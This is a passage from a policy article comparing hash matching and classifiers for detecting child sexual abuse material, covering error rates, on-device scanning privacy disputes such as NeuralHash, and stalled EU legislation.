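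Tech Policy Press' earlier article *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argued that teams without such information set thresholds wrongly and send reviewers to the wrong places. A company that knows about the gap for Black children can lower its threshold or route more images to reviewers, though either choice means reviewers see more innocent pictures.

Wilde's more basic objection to classifiers is that their error rate on new material cannot be established in advance. Known images provide an "answer sheet" for testing a hash, but she argues that none can exist for material nobody has seen. OpenAI's test partly answers this objection. A developer can hold back some past cases during training and measure how many the classifier recognises, which estimates its performance on new images that resemble old ones. The estimate is much less informative about new kinds of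 image, or about offenders who change their behaviour to avoid detection. False alarms are easier to measure because reviewers can check whatever the classifier flags.

Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia have tested classifiers on seized material and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. They accept these rates because missing evidence would be worse. At 5%, a service that checked a million innocent uploads would flag 50,000 of them.

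OpenAI and ROOST both present classifiers as a complement to hash matching. OpenAI has used hash matching to find known images and a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to find possible new ones. Coop, ROOST's free review software, can pass signals from both tools to the same reviewers. Once reviewers confirm a new image, its hash can be added to the shared lists.

A classifier could also catch a listed image that someone has altered to evade the hash, because the image still shows abuse. None of the published figures above measures this, and neural classifiers can also be attacked, though OpenAI's vetting of organisations makes it harder for an attacker to practise attacking this classifier.

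### The dispute over matching on devices

The first argument for matching despite its errors is that the children pictured suffer again each time someone views or shares the images. Most people who share known images probably do not run laboratory attacks first. A service can correct many false matches through review, but it cannot review an image it never detects. End-to-end encryption removes the protection that matching provides, so law enforcement agencies and child safety groups asked companies to delay encryption until they had a comparable way to find abuse. Some of these agencies and groups welcomed the 2021 protocols for on-device matching as a breakthrough.

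Opponents argue that moving the search to people's own devices changes who bears its risks. Hintersdorf and colleagues object that it places users under surveillance without suspicion. It also gives attackers the hash function, which they can study to avoid detection, while people who do nothing to hide their photographs stay under surveillance. *Bugs in our Pockets* and many civil society groups predicted that governments would demand that the search cover other material.

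The experiments on NeuralHash strongly support the claim that a determined attacker can defeat a hash on a device, but they cannot show whether governments would expand the search. Apple's technical safeguards would have made it difficult to expand the search secretly, but they would not have prevented a law that required expanding it openly.

The two sides also compare Apple's design with different alternatives. Matching on the device is more private than scanning photographs on a company's servers, because a company that does that can see all of them, while Apple would have seen only the matches in accounts that passed the limit. It is less private than end-to-end encryption with no scanning, because a third party can learn something about a user's files. Scheffler and Mayer say that a system has "full client privacy" only if detection gives the service and other outsiders no new information.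 A system that automatically reports CSAM cannot meet that standard, however accurate its hash is.

The academic group that proposed one of the 2021 protocols later became reluctant to use it, as Apple eventually did with its own. Scheffler and Mayer do not think systems that disclose encrypted content are trustworthy enough to deploy yet. They see more promise in research on how users could verify what such a system looks for.

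In the EU, the dispute has held up a permanent law on detecting CSAM. Five rounds of negotiations failed over whether authorities could make companies search private messages without suspicion, and the talks were due to resume in September 2026. The European Parliament's position would allow only hash matching against known material. That would exclude classifiers for new images, which account for most of the uncertainty about error rates, but newly made abuse images would go undetected until someone found them another way.
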